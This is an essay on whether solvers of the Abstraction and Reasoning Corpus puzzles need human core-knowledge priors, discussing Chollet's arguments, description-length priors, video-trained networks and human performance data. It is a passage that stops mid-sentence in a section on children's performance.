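# Are human core-knowledge priors needed to learn a task from a few examples? The case of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

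## ARC puzzles and the assumptions behind learning from a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019 as a test of general intelligence for people and machines. In one of the simpler puzzles, each input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In the matching output grid, the blue shape is in the same place and the red shape has moved across the gap to touch it. The solver sees a few such pairs, with no words or stated rule, and then has to draw the output for a new input grid. Most people would probably say that the red thing moves until it hits the blue thing, although the grids are still and nothing in the data marks which cells make up a "thing".

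Chollet thinks people are born with assumptions about objects, number, geometry and goals, and that a machine meant to learn as people do should start with the same ones. Researchers have since tried very different machines on the ARC puzzles, so experiments can now test whether a solver needs these assumptions.

### The format and its three versions

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out the format of ARC tasks. Each task has an average of 3.3 demonstrations and usually one test input, occasionally two or three. A demonstration is an input grid and its correct output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours. For each test input, the solver must choose the output grid's height and width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole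 answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, to make up for slight ambiguities and slips in filling in the grid. Later competitions allow two, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A solver's score is the share of tasks it gets right.

The 2019 collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Most of the older tasks involve a single transformation, such as objects falling. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, combined several rules that interact or that the solver must apply in the right order. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.

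ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in sixteen colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. There are no instructions. As ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player must find out what the actions do and also what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. (The foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up, runs the competitions.)

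Comparing ARC scores from different sets of tasks can mislead. Chollet's original design had 400 training tasks, a public evaluation set of 400, and 200 hidden tasks. There are now two hidden sets, both unpublished. The organisers keep the private set for competitions, but they test outside companies' models on the semi-private set, so some of it may leak. Each hidden set has 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 120 in ARC-AGI-2, and 55 games in ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-1, solvers have generally found the public evaluation set easier than the private one. ARC-AGI-2 corrected this by balancing the sets until average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. In ARC-AGI-3, the 25 public games are deliberately easier.

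Machines now do well even on the later versions of ARC. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, where the best models had scored below 1% in March. In December, four competition teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### Why a few examples never settle the rule

"Move the red shape until it touches the blue one" fits every demonstration of the puzzle above. "Move the smaller shape to the larger" might fit too, as might "move the red shape four cells" if the gap was four cells wide each time. One could also contrive a rule that fits, such as reproducing the demonstrated outputs for the demonstrated inputs and turning any other grid solid green. For any answer a solver might draw, some contrived rule fits all the demonstrations and yields that answer. A 9 by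 10 grid with ten colours allows 10<sup>90</sup> possible answers, and the demonstrations by themselves exclude none of them. More demonstrations would reduce the set of fitting rules but still leave at least one for every possible answer.

Something other than the examples therefore has to make the choice. A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some rules over others before it sees the examples. It may be innate, a programmer may have written it in, or the learner may have picked it up from earlier tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* separates prior knowledge, which a solver brings to a task, from experience, which is the new information it gathers about that task. In the notation of probability,

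$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{rule}).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second measures how well the rule accounts for what the learner saw. In most scientific work the measurements are noisy, so the second factor can distinguish many competing rules by how closely they fit. ARC demonstrations are free of noise by design. If a rule determines the output completely, the second factor is 1 when the rule reproduces every demonstration and 0 when it fails on any of them. The demonstrations therefore don't change the ranking among the rules that fit them all. If a solver prefers "until it touches" to "four cells" when both fit, the preference comes entirely from its prior.

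The No Free Lunch theorem generalises the point. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning algorithm does equally well on cases outside its training data if performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. For problems with two possible answers, the average is 50%, no better than tossing a coin (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). For any case outside the training data, half of the problems that agree with that data have "yes" as the correct answer and half have "no", so an algorithm is right in half of them whatever it answers. The theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern.

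Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average over all possible problems as a mathematical tool and warns against reading it as a description of the world. He concludes that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. He adds that knowing real problems are far from uniform is not enough, because this leaves open which algorithm suits them. One of his examples is a scientist who compares several methods on held-out data and then adopts the one that did worst. Without some assumption about how the methods relate to the problems, we cannot prove that adopting the one that did best is wiser.

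So a learner needs assumptions. How specific they have to be, and whether they have to be the human ones, the theorem leaves open.

### Core knowledge

Developmental psychology has produced a list of fairly specific ones. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, rejected two older pictures of the mind, one in which it is a single general learning device and one in which it is a large collection of special-purpose devices. In their theory people start with a few separate systems, each with its own principles and its own characteristic limits, and build later skills on top of them. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler named four:

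- Objects. Infants expect an object to move as a connected whole, to follow an unbroken path, and to affect another object only by touching it. They can keep about three objects in mind at a time.
- Agents and their actions. Agents pursue goals, by efficient means, and respond to one another. Infants do not interpret the motions of inanimate objects in this way.
- Number. This sense is approximate. Six-month-olds can tell two collections apart if one is twice the size of the other, and adults manage at ratios of about 1.15 to 1.3. It covers sounds and actions as well as visible things, and it supports rough addition and subtraction.
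- Space, meaning the distances, angles and left-right relations of the surrounding surfaces. Disoriented children find their bearings by the geometry of their surroundings, and under some conditions they fail to use a coloured wall as a landmark.

They also proposed a fifth candidate, a system for telling potential members of one's own social group from outsiders. Part of their evidence was that six-month-olds looked longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language than at one who had spoken a foreign one. Spelke, Bernier and Skerry (2013) later divided space into two systems, one for the places through which people navigate and one for geometrical forms. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The social system now centres on the experiences people share and the relationships they form.

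In one experiment on objects, for example, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a straight rod with its middle hidden behind another object until the infants looked at it less. They then removed the covering object and showed, in turn, one complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. Infants look longer at what seems to them a change, so longer looking at the two short rods would mean that they had seen the half-hidden rod as a single object. When the rod had been still, looking time rose equally for both displays, which suggests that the infants had not judged whether it was whole. When its visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants saw it as one connected object. They did so even when the experimenters moved the infant's chair along with the rod to keep its image centred in the infant's view, so they were relying on the rod's motion through the scene.

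Infants can learn a good deal in four months, and psychologists dispute how much of this knowledge is innate. Even if all of it were, it would only loosely match what ARC requires. ARC grids don't move, so a solver has to divide them into objects by contact or colour, but the infants in this experiment drew no conclusion when the rod was still. ARC tasks can also require exact counts, and an adult's approximate number sense is not precise enough to tell eight squares from nine, a ratio of 1.125.

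### Programs, languages and description length

A programmer can give a machine such assumptions by building them into the language in which it writes its rules. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a set of example inputs and outputs, as in ARC. The search usually runs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose basic commands suit one kind of problem. A DSL for grids might have commands such as "find objects", "reflect" and "move until touching".

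Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, describe the standard method, which they call generate and check. A generator proposes programs from the DSL, and in their own version the more probable ones come first. A checker runs each program on the demonstrations and throws it out if any output is wrong. The machine then applies a surviving program to the test input. In symbols,

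$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P_{\text{gen}}(\text{program}) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{program reproduces every example}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is the earlier formula again, with the generator in the role of the prior. A program that passes the check is very likely to work on a new input too, as Acquaviva and colleagues note, and they attribute this to the bias of the DSL. The freak rules that fit the demonstrations and go wrong everywhere else are mostly hard to write in it.

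The method depends on the DSL. If the language cannot express contact, no search will find a short program for the red and blue puzzle. But adding commands makes the search larger. With a hundred commands, there are ten billion sequences of five and a trillion of six. For most problems in program synthesis, researchers can fix a suitable language in advance. ARC comes without one, and Chollet deliberately did not formally define the range of tasks, so anyone writing a DSL for it must guess what the hidden tasks will need.

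Several programs may still pass the check, and many solvers then prefer the shortest. Description length is the number of bits needed to write a rule, or some data, in a given language. The usual prior gives a rule of *L* bits a weight proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its probability. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No procedure can compute it in general, so practical methods use short descriptions that they can find. The minimum description length principle extends the idea to imperfect rules. The learner adds the bits needed to write each rule to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and picks the rule with the smallest total.

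Some rough arithmetic shows how strong this preference is. The rule that turns every other grid green has to contain three output grids of 90 cells each. Specifying one of ten colours takes 3.3 bits per cell, so each grid takes about 299 bits and all three take about 897. A program of five commands from a DSL of a hundred takes about 33 bits, so a prior of this form makes the short program 2<sup>864</sup> times as probable.

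But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. "Move until touching" is a single command in the imagined DSL and takes under seven bits. In a language that can only read and set single cells, the same rule needs a routine for finding connected shapes, another for shifting them, and a test for contact. The difference hardly matters for large bodies of data, because a translator between two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed length to any program. But with only three small grids, the translator could easily be longer than everything else in the puzzle. A preference for short rules in ARC can therefore bring in assumptions about objects and contact through the choice of commands, so we have to check the language before calling a solver free of them.

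Goldblum and colleagues make the best case that a general preference for simplicity can achieve a lot by itself. They argue that real data sets from very different fields are all highly compressible, and that neural networks favour compressible patterns even outside the field they were built for. This counts against the common argument, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner. In one test, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do better than others once simpler problems get more weight. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type merely assume a particular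 prior. He is right, but the objection matters less for ARC than it seems to, because a preference for simplicity is a far less specific prior than a list of expectations about objects, agents and number. Chollet doubted that such a preference would be enough, and did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to work well on the test input.

Whether a learner needs human priors also matters for AI safety. Acquaviva and colleagues count a set of ARC demonstrations as a "natural program", an instruction that one person composes and another can carry out without prior agreement. This presumably works because the two people share priors. Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that have no model of human beings. People would have to give such a system tasks without relying on language or on its guesses about what they want, so examples are an obvious choice. If only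 a learner with human assumptions can read the examples as people intend, the designers would have to put back some of what they meant to leave out.

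## Chollet's argument that solvers need human core knowledge

Chollet objected to how researchers measured progress in AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but its builders had learned how to make a chess machine and very little about human thought. Many people in the 1970s had expected such a machine to need general abilities, because they thought chess took the full range of human reasoning. Chollet concluded that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance. They can code the solution by hand, or supply so much training data that the machine has met almost every situation before. Given unlimited data, a program that looks up the most similar past situation in a table could master any video game while hardly generalising.

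Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills. To measure that, a tester has to know what each test-taker started with, which is why he built human assumptions into ARC.

### From learning in general to a list of priors

Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that a learner must make assumptions. He thinks the assumptions people are born with are the reason they can learn some kinds of things from so little data, and don't hold them back.

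Chollet also argues that human intelligence is general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, apparently because it resembles finding their way on foot. But at finding the longest route, they do worse than one of the crudest known methods, which is always going to the farthest point. They pack flat shapes well and solid ones much less well, and they cannot manage four dimensions. Chollet compares this with the human body, which can climb Everest and swim across lakes although it evolved for neither, but would die almost anywhere in the universe. He therefore abandons the idea of a universal scale of intelligence. Any measure needs a range of tasks, and he thinks the only range we can assess at present is the tasks that matter to people.

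A comparison between people and machines on human tasks then needs an account of what people start with. Chollet sorts human priors into reflexes, assumptions about how to learn, and knowledge about the world. Reflexes are too specific to matter here. In his view, assumptions about how to learn are intelligence itself, so a test should measure them rather than control for them. That leaves knowledge about objects, space, number and goals. A fair test should list all the knowledge it assumes, keep it as close as possible to what is innate, and leave out anything people learn later, such as words, arrows, cats or chess. Knowledge and ways of learning are not always easy to separate, though. Chollet admits that the ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as either, and a tester would have to treat it differently in each case.

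Chollet based his list of priors on core knowledge theory. He called the theory a credible foundation for a test, while noting that psychologists had not settled which priors people are born with. He expected the list to be short because evolution passes information into DNA very slowly, and only about features of the environment that stay the same for a very long time. By his account, these priors are therefore old, and other primates have most of them too.

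### The four groups as they appear in the grids

Chollet lists three assumptions about objects. First, the solver has to divide a grid into objects, either by which cells touch or by which share a colour. A shape in two colours is one object by touch but two by colour. Second, the solver has to assume that an object is still there when something covers it or when stray cells clutter the grid. One of his example puzzles consists of removing such noise. Third, the solver has to assume that objects affect each other by contact. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and in another, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off.

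**Goals.** In Chollet's example, the solver has to extend a line that turns at obstacles and reaches a target efficiently. ARC doesn't include time, but people can see the input grid as the start of a process and the output grid as its end, and suppose that something in the process was pursuing a goal. Chollet conceded that this prior "may not be strictly necessary to solve ARC", though he thought it likely to help. His caution is understandable, because a program can draw the right answer by extending the line and turning it at each obstacle, without any concept of a goal.

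Some puzzles require basic number skills. In one, the solver sees several kinds of object and has to output the most common kind. Others involve sorting objects by size, adding and subtracting, or repeating a pattern a fixed number of times. Quantities stay below about ten.

Chollet's geometry and topology priors cover symmetry, rotation, enlargement, copying, connecting points, and the difference between inside and outside. In one puzzle, the solver fills in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. In another, the solver draws the mirror images of a shape around a marker.

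Chollet was unsure whether he had chosen the right list of priors. He named this as a weakness of ARC, because the nature of innate knowledge is an open problem and it is unclear whether the puzzles capture it correctly. His doubt was reasonable, since the principles for objects that Spelke and Kinzler described cover contact, for example, but not the angle at which a line should bounce. The podcaster Patel raised a similar point with him in 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, suggesting that people recognise bouncing because they have seen arcade games such as Pong. Chollet replied that he would count bouncing and trajectories as core knowledge.

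The list has since changed. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize Foundation names objects, geometry and topology, "basic physics" (gravity, momentum and bouncing) and "agentness", the recognition that some things act with intent. Number no longer has its own entry, and the entry on agents has lost its qualification. ARC has never used the system for social beings on Spelke's longer list. These differences would matter little for a practical test, but they matter for the claim that solvers need core knowledge, because that claim can never be proved wrong if the list grows to include whatever a puzzle turns out to require.

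### Fairness, efficiency and necessity

People who cite Chollet for the view that machines need human priors may mean that these priors are needed for a fair comparison with people (the fairness claim), to learn from only a few examples (the efficiency claim), or to solve the tasks at all (the necessity claim). His paper supports these claims to very different degrees.

It is most explicit about fairness. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, and would bar from the test any system that starts with more extensive ones. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), on a solver that evolves its programs, takes ARC's priors in the same way, as the basis for a fairer comparison. Yet even here Chollet says that shared priors are "not strictly necessary". His reason lies in his definition of intelligence, which in outline is an average over tasks of

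$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

*Priors* here is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system's starting state already accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system takes in, measured against the same solution. Because the two are added, one can make up for the other. A system that starts at 0.6 and takes in 0.2 gets the same score as one that starts at 0.2 and takes in 0.6, if both reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty. Nobody can measure these quantities fully in practice, so Chollet proposes matching the priors instead. The fairness claim is advice about measurement, so no solver's score could refute it.

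Chollet's efficiency claim is that a system without innate human knowledge would be "at a critical disadvantage compared to humans" in turning a given amount of experience into skill at a human task. A learner can overcome this disadvantage with more experience, but an ARC puzzle has only about three demonstrations, so the extra experience has to come from outside it, for instance from other puzzles. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one with less prior knowledge counts as more intelligent. A machine that solved ARC from the demonstrations alone, with no human assumptions, would therefore score higher than a person.

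Chollet gives much less support for the claim that the priors are necessary. He writes that general AI systems should "hard-code" the principles of core knowledge. He also sketches a generate-and-check solver for ARC, with a domain-specific language whose commands express core knowledge. He says that writing this language would require hard-coding the priors, and he calls this subproblem critical to progress towards general AI. Several teams later built solvers on roughly this plan. But these are recommendations about how to build a solver, and other passages count against necessity. He says that a system with fewer priors may take the test, and that the one prior about agents may be dispensable. He also suggests that the 400 training puzzles could be used to familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge. If a machine can learn the priors that way, nobody has to hard-code them. Chollet and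 colleagues now describe the public training tasks as designed to expose test-takers to every prior they will need.

A solver can therefore be evidence against one claim but not another. The efficiency claim would fail if a machine without human priors learned the rules from little more than the demonstrations. If the machine first needed millions of practice puzzles, its success would count against only the necessity claim, and its need for so much practice would, if anything, support the efficiency claim.

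### Two rules in two languages

An invented puzzle shows what the efficiency claim amounts to in numbers. In its one demonstration the input has a red block of four cells and two separate blue cells, and the correct answer is "blue". Two rules fit:

- Rule A gives the colour with the most objects. There are two blue objects and one red one.
- Rule B gives the colour with the fewest cells. There are two blue cells and four red ones.

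The test input has three separate red cells and one blue block of two cells. Rule A gives red because there are three red objects and one blue object, while Rule B gives blue because there are two blue cells and three red cells.

Suppose a solver writes its rules in a language with a command for finding objects, and that rule A takes 12 bits in it and rule B 16. Another solver has a language that can refer only to single cells. It has to spell out what an object is, so rule A takes 60 bits, while rule B takes 12. If both solvers have the usual preference for short rules, the odds of A against B are

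$$\frac{2^{-12}}{2^{-16}} = 2^{4} = 16 \quad \text{with objects}, \qquad \frac{2^{-60}}{2^{-12}} = 2^{-48} \quad \text{with cells only}.$$

| Language | Rule A | Rule B | Odds before the test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an object command | 12 bits | 16 bits | 16 to 1 for A | red |
| Cells only | 60 bits | 12 bits | about 281 trillion to 1 for B | blue |

The demonstration does not change these odds, because both rules reproduce it, and a hundred more demonstrations on which the rules agree would not change them either. The two solvers see the same evidence and give different answers, and each answer is reasonable given the odds that solver started with.

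Another demonstration, with five single red cells, a blue block of three and the answer "red", would separate the rules. Rule A correctly gives red, but Rule B gives blue, so Rule B's probability falls to zero in both languages. A single noiseless example thus eliminates a lead of 281 trillion to one, which seems very encouraging for a learner with the wrong priors.

Ruling out B helps less than it seems to, because B was only one of A's rivals. Consider the rule "red if the grid has more than six coloured cells, otherwise blue". The first demonstration has six coloured cells and the second has eight, so this rule fits both. The test input has five, so the rule gives blue. Because it does not involve objects, it might take 20 bits in either language. With an object command, rule A is still 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, times as probable as the new rule. With cells only, the new rule is 2<sup>40</sup>,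 or about a trillion, times as probable as A, and the solver still answers blue. A further demonstration could rule this one out too, but another rule would then take its place.

There are fewer than 4,096 bit strings shorter than 12 bits, and about 10<sup>18</sup> shorter than 60. Not all of them are working programs, so these are upper limits on the number of rules that could outrank A. If each demonstration has one of two colours as its answer and removes about half of the remaining rivals, removing them all takes about 12 demonstrations in the language with objects and about 60 in the other. ARC answers are whole grids, so each one excludes far more than half. The cells-only learner still needs more examples to learn the same rule, and the efficiency claim is limited to that difference.

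A learner could overcome this handicap by acquiring the object prior through learning. In this example, the definition of an object accounts for 48 of the 60 bits. If the learner wrote that definition once and reused it in 400 training puzzles, it would add an average of 0.12 bits per puzzle, and rule A would then need only about 12 bits.

This arithmetic doesn't show that "object" is the right command to have. A language in which "more than six coloured cells" was a single command would make that rule shorter to write instead. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives the example of a long random string, which normally has no short description. If the language gains one short command that prints the string, its description length drops to almost nothing. Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty has the same problem. It is the number of bits needed to turn the shortest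 solution for the training cases into a solution for the test cases, divided by the length of the test solution. Gurevich notes that if this fraction is 1/100 in one language and both lengths are a million bits greater in another, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so the same task goes from almost no difficulty to nearly the maximum. Gurevich thinks that the approach can do without this mathematical foundation, and he is probably right. The argument about priors depends only on the observation that rules are easier to find in a language that suits them.

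Chollet also warned that the simplest program that fits the past cases leaves out any information not needed to fit them. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule, that positive numbers are true, fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

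The warning is sound, but the example doesn't show that length was the problem. The longer program did better because it was built on the assumption that nearby points share a label, which happened to suit the data. A language with a "nearest" command would make the same program short. In a 2024 discussion with Patel, Chollet described the minimum description length principle as the idea that the shortest program generalises best, and agreed that compressing a solution leads to generalisation. He was talking about a network mastering one skill, not about new puzzles. Even so, his work doesn't seem to contain a settled case against simplicity as a prior for ARC.

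### Could a machine learn the priors from video?

One objection accepts that solvers need the priors but holds that they could learn them from data, so nobody would have to supply them. Footage of the world repeatedly shows that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and push what they touch. A neural network could in principle store in its weights anything a programmer could write as commands, so the question is whether training would put the priors there, and on what data.

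It seems that a network can learn some of the priors from data. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained a network called V-JEPA on ordinary video with parts masked out. The network had to predict its own learned representation of the missing parts rather than their pixels. Garrido and colleagues then used a method from infant research. They showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and used the size of its prediction errors as a measure of surprise. It picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one set of pairs and 66% and 62% of the time on two harder sets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on as little as 128 hours of video was enough to beat chance. They conclude that a network doesn't need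 built-in core knowledge to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

The detailed results are less favourable to the objection. The network did much better than untrained copies of itself on whether objects persist, but showed no significant gain on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the video's low frame rate was the cause. The red and blue puzzle depends on this kind of contact between objects. Success also depended on what the designers had the network predict, as well as on the data, because a network trained to predict pixels scored near chance. That choice is also a prior, though a much more general one than a list of facts about objects.

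In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) used ARC itself to compare a model trained to generate video with a language model of similar size. They left the original weights of both unchanged and trained small sets of added weights on the puzzles. For the video model, they turned each demonstration into a short clip that shows the input grid for the first half and the output grid for the second. The language model got the same grids as text. With two attempts per test input, the video model solved 16.75% of the tasks and the language model 8%. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025), an earlier study of a similar method, stresses that pretraining had included nothing that resembled ARC. Training on video appears to teach something that carries over to coloured grids, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that training and how much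 from seeing pictures instead of text. Both scores were low even for 2025.

Chollet has largely accepted the objection. When Patel asked whether core knowledge has to be hard-coded, he answered, "Core knowledge can be learned." He said people are born with a little of it and acquire most of it through experience by about the age of four. He also said that a solver should learn its basic commands from examples, which reverses his 2019 advice. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues likewise say that children acquire these priors very early. Three months later, however, the ARC Prize Foundation still described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge". Psychologists are divided on the same point. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) praise the evidence Spelke collected, but object that she treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and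 so fails to explain how it develops in a child.

All this refutes the advice to hard-code priors, but not the efficiency claim, which concerns what a solver assumes when it starts a puzzle, however it acquired the assumption. A network that has learned from video that objects persist has that prior just as much as a network whose programmer coded it in. It has also had a great deal of experience, which Chollet's formula would count. Some of the footage also shows people doing things for a purpose, since HowTo100M, one of the collections that Garrido and colleagues used, consists of instructional videos.

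Chollet also told Patel that large language models certainly possess core knowledge. The models did badly on ARC at the time, which he attributed to their inability to put together new programs on the spot. If he was right on both points, a solver can have all the priors on the list and still fail.

### Must the assumptions be human?

The other objection is to the first step of the argument. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that they must be human ones, so Chollet needs a further premise for that conclusion.

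Chollet defined the range of ARC tasks as anything that ARC's demonstrations can express using only core knowledge. People wrote the puzzles, and when several rules fit the demonstrations, the correct answer follows from the one the puzzle's author had in mind. A solver therefore has to match a human choice. In Wolpert's terms, its assumptions have to be aligned with a set of problems that human assumptions produced. This is a reason to expect human priors to help on ARC in particular.

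But a solver can match people's choices without making them for the same reasons. In the invented puzzle, the rule "red if the number of red cells is odd, otherwise blue" fits both demonstrations, which have four and five red cells. The test input has three, so the rule gives red, as rule A does. A solver that used this rule would score full marks without any concept of an object. It would fail on a grid with four single red cells and a blue block of three, so a solver can't get through hundreds of different puzzles by this kind of luck. It might if its choices agreed with people's more systematically. A learner that favours symmetry, repetition and short descriptions could rank many rules as people do without being given any information about people, because those features are in the grids themselves.

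The claim that solvers need human core knowledge is more plausible for some of the four groups of priors than for others. Reflection and rotation are symmetries of a square grid, and a designer who knew nothing about infant cognition might well build them into a solver. Counting depends almost as little on a human point of view. Objects are a less clear case, because grouping cells by contact or by colour can give different objects, and whoever made the task must have chosen one grouping. Assumptions about goals seem the most likely to need something like a human point of view, but Chollet thought a solver might manage without them.

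### The prediction about human demonstrations

Chollet expected that if a machine solved ARC at a human level, people could program it by showing it a handful of examples. Because it would share the priors behind human thought, he reasoned, it could learn roughly the same range of tasks as people. It would also be easy to work with, because "it would readily understand human demonstrations" and behave as people expect. He called these claims highly speculative and compared them to the psychologist Allen Newell's hopes for chess in 1973.

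In 2024 Chollet repeated to Patel his hope that people could program computers by showing them the output they want. He said this would be possible if a solver succeeded after training only on core knowledge, and not by practising on so many generated puzzles that some resembled the test.

The condition is needed because the prediction follows from the shared priors, not from the score. If a machine reaches a human score without sharing those priors, its answers match people's on the test puzzles, but Chollet's reasoning gives no grounds to expect them to match on a new kind of task. The average ARC score is a poor guide to whether a machine shares human priors, since on many puzzles different assumptions may lead to the same grid. Better evidence comes from cases like the test input in the invented puzzle, where the demonstrations fit two reasonable rules and a person and a machine each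 have to choose one without help.

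## People: how they solve the puzzles and what happens when their assumptions fail

People's scores on ARC show how much human priors help, whether those priors are innate or learned. ARC's creators call its tasks "easy for humans", which is truer of people as a group than of any one person.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Most were given five puzzles picked at random from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks. On average, ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. Participants did a practice puzzle first, then had up to three attempts at each puzzle with no time limit. After each attempt, they learned only whether it was right.

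| Attempts allowed | Training tasks solved | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

On the evaluation tasks, 242 of 946 people dropped out. Counting all their missing puzzles as failures lowers the score after three attempts from 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 68.9%. Results also varied widely between people, as a third of those who got evaluation tasks solved every one they tried and a sixth solved none.

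Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues think this figure is a better measure of human ability than the averages, because the averages partly reflect how hard online workers will try for a given rate of pay. They have a point, but about ten people tried each puzzle, and no single person solved 790. The best evidence on individual ability comes from Chollet and colleagues, who report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set.

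Most wrong answers were fairly close. About 70% of them had the right height and width, and on average about 19% of the cells in those grids were wrong. Roughly one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid from the puzzle, usually the test input. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, classes 15.6% of the 7,809 distinct wrong grids as near misses or trivial errors. Most of the others probably come from a mistaken idea of the rule.

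A second attempt raised the number of correct answers by about a fifth on the training tasks and a quarter on the evaluation tasks, even though participants knew only that their first answer was wrong. So the intended rule often isn't the most likely one under human priors, but it ranks high enough that people reach it in two or three tries. This took some effort, with people pausing to think for more than a minute per attempt on average, not counting time spent drawing.

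For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues brought 407 members of the public into a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Participants got 62% of 13,405 attempts right, counting attempts at candidate tasks that were left out of the final collection. On the final tasks, they got 66% right, or 75% if each task counts equally. A correct answer took a median of 2.2 minutes.

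The organisers also report that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but they selected tasks for this. They kept a task only if at least two people solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. This matters for Chollet's argument because the rule removes puzzles whose author made assumptions that other people don't share. Human priors therefore suit the remaining puzzles partly because people with those priors chose them.

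### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation chose the ARC-AGI-3 games in a similar way. At a test centre in San Francisco, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it.

ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The public games are meant to be easier than the rest, so a typical person will probably not finish an ARC-AGI-3 game. ARC Prize compares the efficiency of AI models with that of a "median human", but this is the median among players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

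The foundation tried to keep learned conventions out of the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while they played, and the recordings suggest that players use some anyway. In 37 of 144 completed games, players compared what they saw with something outside the game. One took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea when it didn't work as one. Another headed for a green square at the end of a maze before seeing any evidence that it was the goal.

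These players usually recovered from their mistakes. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal, and in 916 of these cases the player later reached it. But the researchers kept only games that ended in success, so we don't know how often a wrong analogy made someone give up.

### Children

Chollet told Patel that people have acquired most of their core knowledge by about the age of four. If that knowledge were enough, four-year-olds should be able to solve at least easy ARC puzzles. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) considered ARC puzzles too hard for children, so they made sixteen simpler ones. Eight used 3 by 3 grids and tested ideas such as colour and position, and the other eight used 5 by 5 grids and ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle had one demonstration, and solvers had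 one attempt.

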